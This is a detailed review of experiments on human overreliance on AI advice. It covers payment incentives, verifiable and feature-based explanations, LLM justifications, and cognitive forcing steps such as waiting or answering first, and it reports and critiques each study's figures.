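Holstein and colleagues tested a different way of paying people. They asked 180 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, people could accept an AI's answer or classify it themselves. One group earned six pence for every right answer. A second group earned three pence, plus three more if they had worked out the right answer themselves. A third group earned three pence, plus six more if they had worked out the right answer themselves when the AI had low confidence. In every group, the most a person could earn was £1.80.

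The bonus for pictures where the AI had low confidence reduced overreliance and improved the final answers. A bonus on every picture led some people to pursue the extra money at the expense of getting answers right. That bonus rewarded people for ignoring the AI even when it was probably right.

Other experiments paid people for right answers. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, which had 450 participants, payment and feedback roughly doubled how often people rejected a chatbot's faulty advice. Participants in the paid group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also followed correct advice slightly more often than the others (92.2% of cases compared with 87.6%), so the payment and feedback did not simply make them suspicious of everything the chatbot said.

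People given payment and feedback still did worse with a faulty chatbot than without one. Everyone attempted one puzzle without a chatbot, and on that puzzle the payment and feedback raised the share of right answers from 42.4% to 64.2%. On puzzles where the chatbot was faulty, they raised it from 30.7% to 45.5%. The faulty chatbot lowered the share by about 12 percentage points without the incentives and about 19 with them. One puzzle per person is a rough baseline, but there is no sign that the incentives reduced the harm from wrong advice relative to working alone. The incentives didn't achieve the goal Nave gives in a Wharton Executive Education article (2026), which is AI that helps people when it is right and leaves them no worse off when it is wrong.

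Marcoccia and colleagues used film questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, which makes for a harder test of the choice account. The 3,132 people in their five experiments could also say they didn't know. In the first two experiments, which had no money at stake, people without the AI said this for 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask the AI.

The other three experiments included groups who gained or lost ten cents per answer and could decline at no cost. In the first, the stakes modestly reduced requests for AI advice. In the second, the researchers reminded 843 people of the stakes before every question, in case people in the earlier experiment had forgotten them. Average requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and right answers rose from 11% to 16%. In the third, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the stakes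 raised right answers from 7% to 14%. People without the AI got about 27% right in the last two experiments, with or without money at stake.

The researchers didn't record whether people looked up answers elsewhere. If the stakes had led many people to look, those without the AI should have improved too, but in these two experiments they didn't. The gain among people with the AI therefore came mostly from ignoring its advice more often.

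Even so, people with money at stake followed a lot of bad advice. The effort of checking can't fully explain this, because declining to answer took no effort and cost nothing. In the experiment where advice appeared automatically, people with stakes got 14% of the questions right, declined 7% and got the rest wrong. They lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions. People who had stakes but no AI lost about 4 cents, mostly because they declined far more often.

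A false belief about the AI's accuracy is a better explanation. In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues asked people how confident they were. Among those with money at stake, people who had the AI gave an average of 73.5 out of 100, and people without it gave 37.7. Someone with a 73.5% chance of being right would gain nearly five cents per question, on average, by answering. Answering was therefore reasonable given what these people seem to have believed, and a larger payment would only have made it look more attractive. Payments help most when people already suspect that the AI may be wrong, or when feedback shows them that it is.

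Payments for accuracy don't always reduce overreliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of helping people rate an AI's output and found that a bonus for accuracy did not raise overall accuracy, whether or not the raters had AI help. The bonus did not appear to reduce overreliance either, although raters seemed to do better on harder examples. A bonus can make people try harder, but that helps only if they can find the error, as anyone with enough patience could in the mazes.

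### Errors that anyone can see

Unlike most explanations, the highlighted path proves whether the AI's answer is right. A path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall can't lead to the wrong exit, and every wrong path in the experiments crossed a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose such "perfect" explanations so that poor ones wouldn't make the results harder to interpret. They note that many common kinds of explanation, such as a list of the features that most influenced an AI's prediction, don't necessarily show whether the prediction is true.

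Checking is harder when an explanation can look fine even though the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI says that a lease requires sixty days' notice and quotes a supporting clause. The worker can confirm in seconds that the clause is in the lease, and may then think no further checking is necessary. But a later clause might change the notice period to ninety days, which the worker wouldn't learn from the quotation. Participants in the maze experiments never faced this risk. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also argues that the cost-benefit theory is too limited to apply to explanations in general.

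Explanations that are much easier to check than the task itself may also be rare. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few techniques for producing them, and added, "Maybe we need to build some." The maze experiments show what such explanations could achieve, but not how to make them for a medical diagnosis or a legal question.

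The mazes also didn't test the verification cost of needing special knowledge, because anyone can see that a line crosses a wall. The conditions differed only in the time, effort and attention that checking took. But on hard decisions, explanations can fail when people lack the knowledge to judge them.

In pilot tests, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that small interface details also changed the results. These included showing a progress bar or the total number of questions, naming the AI, telling people which answers were right, and stating the AI's accuracy. The researchers chose the most neutral version of each. Real products have many such features, so the effects could be quite different in size outside the laboratory, and could change again as people get used to a system over months.

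Before the maze experiments, the same researchers tried to test similar predictions on a task closer to everyday work. They registered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with an AI's help. The text was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard version, and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. The effects did not look large, so the researchers stopped with far fewer participants than planned and did not publish the figures.

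Their explanation is that five paragraphs were not really hard. Among people who had the hard version without highlights, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. If finding the answer took so little effort, the highlights could not have saved much. This explanation is plausible and fits the choice account.

But the researchers arrived at this account only after seeing the results. They also suggested that the medium mazes may not have been hard enough after the predicted effect didn't appear there. If researchers can call a task too easy whenever an explanation doesn't help, no result can count against the account. To avoid this, they could time people before the experiment, both on doing the task alone and on checking the explanation, and use the difference to predict how much overreliance will fall.

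## Explanations that help only people who could already judge the answer

Many explanations, unlike the highlighted path in the mazes, help only people who know something about the subject. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested such explanations on decisions that ranged from obvious to doubtful. The explanations seemed to reduce overreliance when people could easily have decided alone, but not when they were unsure.

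### Guessing professions from biographies

The 200 participants read short online biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They classified nine biographies alone, then 19 with an AI's prediction shown above the text. The prediction was right for 14 of the 19. For 97 participants, highlights also marked the words that counted most for and against the prediction. The other 103 saw only the prediction. The researchers didn't tell the participants how accurate the AI was or which answers were right.

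Researchers call such highlights feature-based explanations because they show which features of the input, in this case words, influenced the prediction. The AI was a simple program that based its predictions on which words appeared in a biography, regardless of their order.

Zhang and colleagues graded the 14 biographies that the AI got wrong by how much people agreed about them when they had no AI:

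difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8.

The score is 0 if everyone picks the same profession, 0.5 if 60% do, and 1 if people spread evenly over all five. The score doesn't depend on whether the most popular answer is right, but people working alone got roughly 93% right on the easy biographies (scores below 0.25) and 34% right on the hard ones (above 0.5).

One easy biography describes a woman with a degree in elementary education who began her career at an elementary school. The AI predicted "professor", but she is a teacher. A hard one describes the founder of a centre that helps children overcome learning difficulties, partly through movement. The AI predicted "psychologist", but the right answer was again "teacher".

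Converting the paper's model estimates into percentages shows roughly how often a typical participant chose the AI's wrong answer:

| Biographies | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard | 51% | 74% | 77% |

Seeing the AI's verdict raised the share of people who gave its wrong answer on easy biographies by about 17 points. The highlights removed about half of that increase, but they removed none of the increase on hard biographies. Half of the people who saw no AI made the same mistake as the AI on the hard biographies, so a large part of the 74% and 77% is not overreliance. The researchers had tried to avoid such cases by choosing biographies where most people disagreed with the AI, but they tested this on only 12 volunteers.

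The effect of the highlights changed with difficulty by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.039), but the difference between the two AI groups was not significant for the easy, medium or hard biographies taken separately. The apparent reversal on the hardest biographies is only three points in the table and could easily be chance. There were only three easy and three hard biographies, and the model doesn't account for differences between biographies of the same difficulty.

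Zhang and colleagues had instead expected highlights to make no difference on easy decisions, where people hardly need an AI, and to increase overreliance on hard ones. They analysed only the wrong verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the highlights also made people reject more right ones.

### Why the mazes gave the opposite result

In the maze experiments, the highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only when the mazes were hard. This is compatible with the biography result because "hard" means something different in each task. A hard maze takes longer to solve but has one clear solution, whereas a hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, and rereading it may not settle which profession fits.

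People can check a highlighted path through a maze for walls without knowing the right exit, but to judge highlighted words they must already know which words the AI should have relied on. Suppose the highlights in the schoolteacher's biography fall on "university" and "master's degree". A reader who has noticed the elementary school can see that the AI gave those words too much weight. Now suppose the highlights in the biography of the centre's founder fall on "learning difficulties". Those words do suggest a psychologist, and a reader who is unsure knows of nothing that points to a different answer.

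Zhang and colleagues give much the same explanation, that unsure people lack a reference to check the AI against, but they didn't test it directly. Researchers could do so by teaching some participants how to tell the professions apart and seeing whether the highlights then helped them on the hard biographies.

### More agreement with right and wrong answers

An explanation that people can't judge may still persuade them. In experiments by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 1,626 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, or judged whether beer and book reviews were positive. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so accepting all the AI's answers would not have raised scores much.

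Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions. One of the researchers wrote an argument for each wrong option, so the AI's mistakes came with a reasonable-sounding explanation.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people got 89% right when they saw the AI's verdict and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining the verdict. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so average accuracy stayed about the same.

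Book reviews were the exception, where explaining the verdict improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got these reviews right, which fits the pattern Zhang and colleagues found later. Bansal and colleagues suggest another reason, that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. This is also plausible, because participants got feedback after every answer.

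Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried to rule out independent checking altogether. They gave high school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and asked whether a language model's answers were right. Half of the answers were wrong. The published figures imply these acceptance rates:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
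|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it is right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's full reasoning and the one-sided argument both persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this better for the one-sided argument, because the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about two. Each group had only 25 people, so small differences mean little. But no group was more than 60% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. The full reasoning seemed most useful to people who were familiar with the problem.

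### The argument that explanations must allow verification

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. In their view, it doesn't matter much whether an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer.

They compare two explanations that look alike. In the first, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that states this. A reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, an AI says that a film review is positive and highlights the opening praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Someone has to read the whole review to find this out, so the AI hasn't saved them any work.

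Fok and Weld give two reasons why highlights of the second kind rarely help. The AI can be wrong for a believable reason, as with the film review. It can also be right for a bad reason, and someone who spots the bad reason may then reject the right answer. Someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem themselves.

Whether an explanation helps people verify an answer also depends on the exact question. Suppose an AI says which of three exits has the shortest route and draws the route to that exit. The line is as easy to follow as before, but it doesn't show that the other routes are longer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit would. The maze experiments didn't include this question, so they didn't test the prediction.

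Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 published results. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the pair did outperform both. In the other three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the pair outperformed both without a verifiable explanation, but also did so with no explanation at all. The match is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were published, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgment.

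It can be hard to tell whether an explanation lets people verify an answer, as the LSAT questions show. Fok and Weld classify the written arguments that Bansal and colleagues used for these questions as not allowing verification. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors when they saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the AI's verdict. They also accepted 89.2% of its right answers with explanations, compared with 62.5% without.

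Perhaps people could check these arguments against the question, since everything they needed was on the page. Similar explanations did not help in this way on visual puzzles. In a separate experiment with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues showed the AI's verdict on a puzzle before the explanation. The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate.

### Explanations that help without proving anything

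Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) give the main reply to Fok and Weld in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They point out that an explanation computed from the input and the AI's prediction contains nothing that a perfect reasoner couldn't work out from those two things. Even the highlighted path adds no information to the maze. If explanations help real people, it must be because people don't use all the information they have. An explanation could therefore help without showing whether the answer is right, by prompting someone to use what they know. For example, it could indicate that the AI is unreliable on this case.

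Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews and found that even random highlights, which can't help anyone check an answer, raised accuracy by seven points. This is weak support for their reply. People are little better than chance at this task and the AI was right about 87% of the time, so anything that made people accept more of its answers would have raised their accuracy.

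*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) is a better counterexample. Its 26 participants classified biographies into the same five professions or guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases. Each participant saw feature-based explanations for half of the cases and, for the other half, two similar past cases with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

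| Task | No AI | Feature-based explanations | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% right | 60.6% right | 71.1% right |
| Biographies | 60.0% right | 64.4% right | 71.2% right |

When the AI was wrong, people with feature-based explanations did worse than they had alone, while people with similar cases did about as well as before. The similar cases did not prove the answer, since copying the true answer from the most similar case would have been right only 60% of the time on biographies and 63% on incomes. But if the AI had got both past cases wrong, people became suspicious of its new answer and thought harder.

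The highlights may also have discouraged reading. One participant described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more of the text.

The experiment was small and exploratory. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and they had to think aloud, which probably made them more careful. No group saw only the verdict, so some of the harm on wrong answers may come from the verdict rather than the highlights.

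The similar cases are better described as having changed people's estimate of the error rate, which can make a check worthwhile even if it takes just as much effort. Fok and Weld describe verification as a spectrum, so they could count the similar cases as partial verification. But if every explanation that helps counts as partial verification, no experiment could contradict their rule. The word "only" in their rule is therefore too strong, though their account of why highlights so often fail still looks right.

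### Quick to read but costly to check

More fluent explanations may make errors harder to find. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged a language model's answers to maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. That difference could be chance, but the justifications didn't help much.

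The researchers then used other language models as judges, so this result isn't direct evidence about people. They looked at wrong answers that the judges had missed without a justification. Reading the justification helped the judges catch 72% of these errors in one small model's answers before its developers trained it on people's preferences between responses, and 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong answers sound more convincing. By contrast, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanation. A reader can spot such inconsistencies without knowing the answer.

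The claim that easier checking reduces overreliance therefore applies to the effort of finding out whether the answer is right, which can stay high even when the explanation takes seconds to read. In the break-even example, the worker's time is worth $30 an hour and the AI makes a $20 error 5% of the time. Reading the whole document takes 60 seconds and catches 90% of errors, which saves the equivalent of 108 seconds, for a net gain of 48. Reading only the highlights takes 10 seconds, but if that catches just 10% of errors, it saves the equivalent of 12 seconds, for a net gain of two.

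## A meal-planning experiment that made people think first

The experiments described so far mostly changed the explanation or the reward. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) kept the explanation the same and changed what people had to do before they could use it. In line with the habit account of overreliance, they argue that people rarely study each explanation, because that takes effort, and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. They took their remedy, cognitive forcing, from medicine.

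### Forcing steps in medicine

Doctors sometimes miss a diagnosis they know enough to make, because they recognise a familiar pattern and stop looking. Pat Croskerry proposed in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) that emergency doctors learn to watch their own thinking and apply deliberate rules where errors are common. Some rules would apply to any decision, and others to one specific pitfall.

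*Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes forcing that ranges from strict to gentle. At the strict end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody there can give one by mistake. Gentler versions include checklists, planned time-outs for surgical teams, a rule to exclude the worst possible diagnosis first, and advice to look for evidence against one's first impression. Some emergency doctors don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves, although Croskerry and colleagues knew of no published example of this.

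The medical evidence for such steps is modest. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) combined 26 studies and estimated that such tools can improve diagnosis slightly. The trial in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) found no improvement. In that trial, doctors and medical students worked through ten written cases, each designed to trigger a particular error of judgment. After each case, half of the participants also had to complete a checklist of questions: were they sure, what was missing, could the opposite be true, and what was the worst case?

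The checklist group got an average of 2.8 cases right and the other group 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The checklist group took only slightly longer (about 25 minutes against 23), so O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some people just clicked through the checklist. Most people who started the trial dropped out, and only 76 gave usable answers, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. Doctors who tried the checklist in separate interviews liked it.

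### Swapping one ingredient for another

Buçinca and colleagues wanted a task that people could do without professional training, so they chose nutrition. Online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing at random would get the first choice right 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

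The first choice had a clear answer, because every meal contained one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest. For the second, the researchers ranked the possible replacements by the harmonic mean of carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity, a kind of average that is high only when both numbers are high. They measured flavor similarity as the number of flavor molecules two ingredients share, divided by the number found in either. Nobody could work out that ranking from a photograph, so the first choice is the better test of whether people noticed the AI's mistakes.

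The simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which never had many. For example, if a plate held salmon, asparagus and rice, the AI might miss the rice and suggest a replacement for the asparagus.

The AI's explanation listed the ingredients it recognised and its four best replacements, with each one's estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity. Checking the first choice therefore took little time. Someone who knew that rice is high in carbohydrates and compared the list with the photograph could see that the list left out the rice.

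The researchers compared six designs:

| Design | What people did |
|---|---|
| No AI | Chose from the two lists without help |
| Explanation | Saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once |
| Explanation with confidence | Also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure |
| Answer first | Chose alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could revise |
| On request | Saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button |
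| Wait | Saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestion and explanation |

The last three are the forcing designs. The researchers expected that people who had already answered would be curious about why the AI disagreed, and that people who had asked for an explanation would pay attention to it. They expected that people who had to wait would form their own guess in the meantime and then compare it with the AI's. Everyone who got a suggestion also got an explanation, so the experiment can't show what the explanation added to the suggestion.

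Each participant tried two designs, with 13 meals in each. The first meal was practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12 that counted. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, plus a $3 bonus for the best performer in each of three batches of recruits. The bonuses averaged about 3.5 cents per person across all 260 recruits, so people had very little financial reason to check.

The researchers excluded 49 people who, for more than 55% of the meals, had picked an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. They excluded another 12 who had used only exploratory designs that the paper doesn't report, leaving 199 participants. The 55% limit is lenient, so some of those who remained may also have paid little attention.

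### More errors caught, but no better overall

For the choice of which ingredient to remove, the results were:

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose another wrong ingredient | n/a | 27% | 26% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

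"Ordinary explanations" combines the two designs that showed the AI's suggestion immediately, and "forcing" combines the other three AI designs. The percentages are averages from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants.

When the AI was wrong, 49% of people working alone found the right ingredient, compared with 8% of those who saw the AI's answer with an ordinary explanation. If the groups were otherwise alike, about five in six of the people who could have found the answer alone didn't give it after seeing the AI's, so lack of knowledge can't explain their errors. They probably never looked for an answer of their own, as the habit account predicts. The choice account can also explain this, because finding the ingredient alone took about as much effort as checking the AI's choice, and correct answers earned almost nothing.

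Forcing recovered 19 of the 41 lost points and cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, both statistically significant improvements. Some of the people who accepted the AI's ingredient would have picked it anyway, since half of those without the AI also got these meals wrong. Forcing also seems to have done more than make people disagree with the AI. About half of the answers that differed from the AI's wrong suggestion were right with forcing, compared with about a quarter with ordinary explanations.

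Even so, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy over all 12 meals (57% against 56%). The likely reason is that people with forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right. The paper doesn't give that figure, but the others imply it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so

accuracy when the AI was right = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy when it was wrong) ÷ 0.75.

This gives (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75, or 72%, for ordinary explanations and (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75, or 67%, for forcing. These are estimates from adjusted means, and the five-point drop is small enough to be due to chance. If they are accurate, then over 12 meals forcing added about 0.57 right answers where the AI was wrong and lost about 0.45 where it was right.

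Some of this could come from people who never saw the AI's suggestion, since the on-request design let them skip it, but skipping is unlikely to explain all of it. By the same formula, people without the AI chose correctly on about 40% of the meals that the AI got right. An interface that hid suggestions at random would have to hide about 46% of them to raise accuracy on the AI's errors from 8% to 27%. Accuracy when the AI was right would then drop to about 57%, well below the estimated 67%. People in the forcing designs therefore seem to have become somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

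They still did worse than the AI alone, which chose the right ingredient 75% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues blame part of this gap on overreliance, but failing to use correct suggestions seems to have lowered accuracy more. If people with ordinary explanations had caught the AI's errors as often as people working alone, their overall accuracy would have risen from 56% to about 66%. If they had instead accepted every correct suggestion and still caught only 8% of the errors, it would have risen to 77%.

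So forcing people to think first reduced the smaller loss and may have slightly increased the larger one. It might improve overall accuracy more where people are about as good as the AI, as they were in the maze experiments. In this experiment, people were much less accurate than the AI (42% against 75%), so most of them would have scored higher by accepting all of its suggestions.

The results were weaker for the complete decision, which required getting both ingredients right. In cases where the AI was wrong, 18% of people working without it got both right, compared with 3% with ordinary explanations and 9% with forcing. Forcing didn't significantly reduce how often people accepted the AI's whole wrong suggestion (26% against 30%).

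The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, and neither did the two ordinary ones. But the published counts imply that only about 44 people used each AI design, and each person saw three wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

### How much people minded

After each set of meals, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

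| Statement | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| The task was difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| I would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I trust the AI's suggestions | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |

People rated the forcing designs about a third of a point more complex than the ordinary ones. The two kinds of design didn't differ significantly on the other three ratings. People didn't find the task harder with forcing, and they liked both kinds of AI help better than having none.

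This burden is lighter than some accounts suggest. When participants rated whether they would want to use the system frequently, the interventions averaged 3.62, which is above the midpoint of the scale and not significantly below the rating for ordinary explanations. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* nevertheless reports that participants disliked the interventions.

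According to the paper's abstract, people also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence is correlational. When the AI was wrong, people who liked or trusted the system less tended to choose better, and people who found the task harder were more likely to identify the high-carbohydrate ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted such a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works.

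The correlations could have arisen even if the forcing designs were not themselves unpleasant. Someone who notices that the AI has overlooked the rice has a good reason to trust it less, whichever design they are using. People who liked the system less also found the right ingredient more often when the AI was right, so those who were better at the task may have judged the system more harshly.

The ratings also come from a single session of about 15 minutes. People may tolerate a 30-second wait 12 times, but a doctor who had to wait that long before each of 100 suggestions a day would spend 50 minutes waiting. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted by Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in medicine and law to accept such friction more readily than consumers, who typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. The meal experiment can't test his prediction because participants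 couldn't switch to another system.

### The price of waiting 30 seconds

The time cost of waiting is easy to estimate. Over 12 meals, the waits add up to six minutes. The AI was wrong on three of those meals, and forcing raised the share of correct choices on them by 19 percentage points, which is 0.57 extra right answers. That is about ten and a half minutes for each extra error put right. More generally,

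time per extra error put right = length of wait ÷ (AI's error rate × rise in the share of errors put right).

The estimate assumes that waiting worked as well as the average of the three forcing designs. It also counts the whole wait as lost time, so it is too high if people used some of the wait for thinking they would have done anyway. Buçinca and colleagues tried only one length of wait, and ten seconds might work nearly as well.

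The wait for each extra error corrected grows quickly as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time instead of 25%, and forcing still helped as much with each error, correcting one extra error would take about 53 minutes of waiting. For the office worker whose time is worth $30 an hour, that wait costs about $26, compared with about $5 at the 25% error rate. If an error costs $20, the wait is worthwhile at the 25% error rate but not at 5%.

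Even the $5 figure is too favorable if forcing also makes people reject right suggestions. Subtracting the estimated 0.45 right answers lost leaves a net gain of 0.12 per 12 meals, so six minutes of waiting becomes 50 minutes, or $25, for each additional right answer. The net gain is also small enough that it could easily be zero.

The other two designs have different drawbacks. Answering first takes as long as doing the task alone. That is a few seconds for a photograph of dinner, but it could be an afternoon for a legal question, which would cancel most of the time the AI saves. A request button takes only one click, but people who need the AI's help may never press it.

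### Who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing people to think might widen the gap between those who enjoy effortful thinking and those who don't, since earlier research had found that the first group gets more out of demanding software. They measured this trait, called need for cognition, with four questions and split participants into a higher and a lower half.

| | Higher half, ordinary explanations | Higher half, forcing | Lower half, ordinary explanations | Lower half, forcing |
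|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: right ingredient removed | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI wrong: AI's ingredient accepted | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| All meals: right ingredient removed | 66% | 68% | 45% | 44% |

The researchers conclude that forcing helped the higher half more. When the AI was wrong, forcing led the higher half to get both choices right significantly more often and to accept the AI's ingredient significantly less often. Neither change was significant for the lower half.

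But the evidence that forcing widens the gap is weak. The researchers tested each half separately and don't report a test of the difference between them, and a significant result in only one half doesn't show that the halves differ. For the ingredient to remove, both halves improved significantly, by 21 and 17 points. The lower half also accepted the AI's wrong ingredients 13 points less often, which may well be a real drop that the sample was too small to confirm.

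With ordinary explanations, people in the upper half for enjoyment of thinking accepted the AI's wrong ingredient more often than those in the lower half (77% against 50%). Both halves found the right ingredient equally rarely, so the lower half's lower overreliance doesn't mean they were better at catching errors. They more often chose some other wrong ingredient (38% against 16%), perhaps because they paid less attention to the AI, the photograph or both.

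People who enjoy thinking also minded the forcing designs more. Their average rating for wanting to use the system frequently was significantly lower with forcing (3.44) than with ordinary explanations (3.75), and so was their trust in the AI. Among the half of participants who enjoy thinking less, forcing made no significant difference to either rating. One possible reason is that people who were better at the task noticed more of the AI's mistakes once they had to think, and rated the system lower as a result.

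Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who don't enjoy thinking as much might benefit more from stricter forcing, and would still accept it. But stricter forcing could backfire. The formula used above implies that forcing lowered the lower half's accuracy when the AI was right from about 57% to 50%, and the higher half's from about 85% to 81%. These estimates are even rougher than those for the whole group, but people who do badly alone stand to lose the most accuracy when something steers them away from correct suggestions.

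### Is "stop and think" a useful finding?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who co-wrote the reply to Fok and Weld's argument about verification, questioned the value of this kind of result in a 2022 blog post. She was disappointed by such studies because the solution seems to be just to interrupt people, which had also seemed to improve decisions in research on misinformation and computer security.

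The more substantial objection is that "stop and think" doesn't account for why people weren't thinking. They may have different reasons and respond differently to an interruption. Hullman also expects the harder problems to be those where people already reason deliberately, but from misleading beliefs or intuitions. A pause does little for someone who has thought about the answer and wrongly believes that the AI knows better.

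Even with forcing, people in the meal experiment accepted 48% of the AI's wrong ingredients. Some may have skipped the thinking, as O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect some doctors did. Others may have compared their own guess with the AI's and decided to trust the AI, which was sensible for anyone who knew little about food. The experiment can't separate these groups because it recorded what people chose but not what they believed. In the answer-first design, people's initial choices could help separate them, since they show who chose the right ingredient and then gave it up.

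Hullman also sees value in the research. Interrupting people may have a large effect compared with other remedies, and it is better to say so than to credit a sophisticated new explanation for an improvement that came from the interruption. In a comment under the post, Hullman suggests using a forcing step as a baseline to show how much people gain just from paying attention. Researchers could then test whether a more complicated remedy does better.

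By that standard, the maze experiments lack a group that saw only the verdict after a 30-second wait. Such a group would have helped to show how much of the highlighted path's effect came from easier checking and how much from added attention. The meal experiment used the same explanation in all of its forcing designs, so it can't show whether forcing would work better with an explanation that made errors more obvious, or just as well with no explanation.

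Another commenter disputes that the solution is easy, because people go through much of the day without interrupting themselves. The commenter recalls driving 45 minutes to work on autopilot. If people can't be relied on to stop themselves, an interface that stops them adds something that advice to be careful doesn't.

### Forcing only some decisions

Forcing steps take time and may lead people to reject correct suggestions, so Buçinca and colleagues propose using them only for the small share of decisions where they would help most. Software would have to predict, for each decision, how well the person and the AI would do with and without a forcing step. The researchers suggest basing that prediction on the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition.

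Making people wait only when the AI is uncertain could save a lot of time if its uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. If software could pick out a set of suggestions of which half were wrong, a 30-second wait before only those would add about five minutes for each extra error corrected, half as much as waiting before every meal. People would also have fewer correct suggestions to reject. But any errors the AI made confidently would go through without a pause, and people might start to take the lack of a pause as a sign that the answer was safe, much as the medical students seem to have treated a missing alert.

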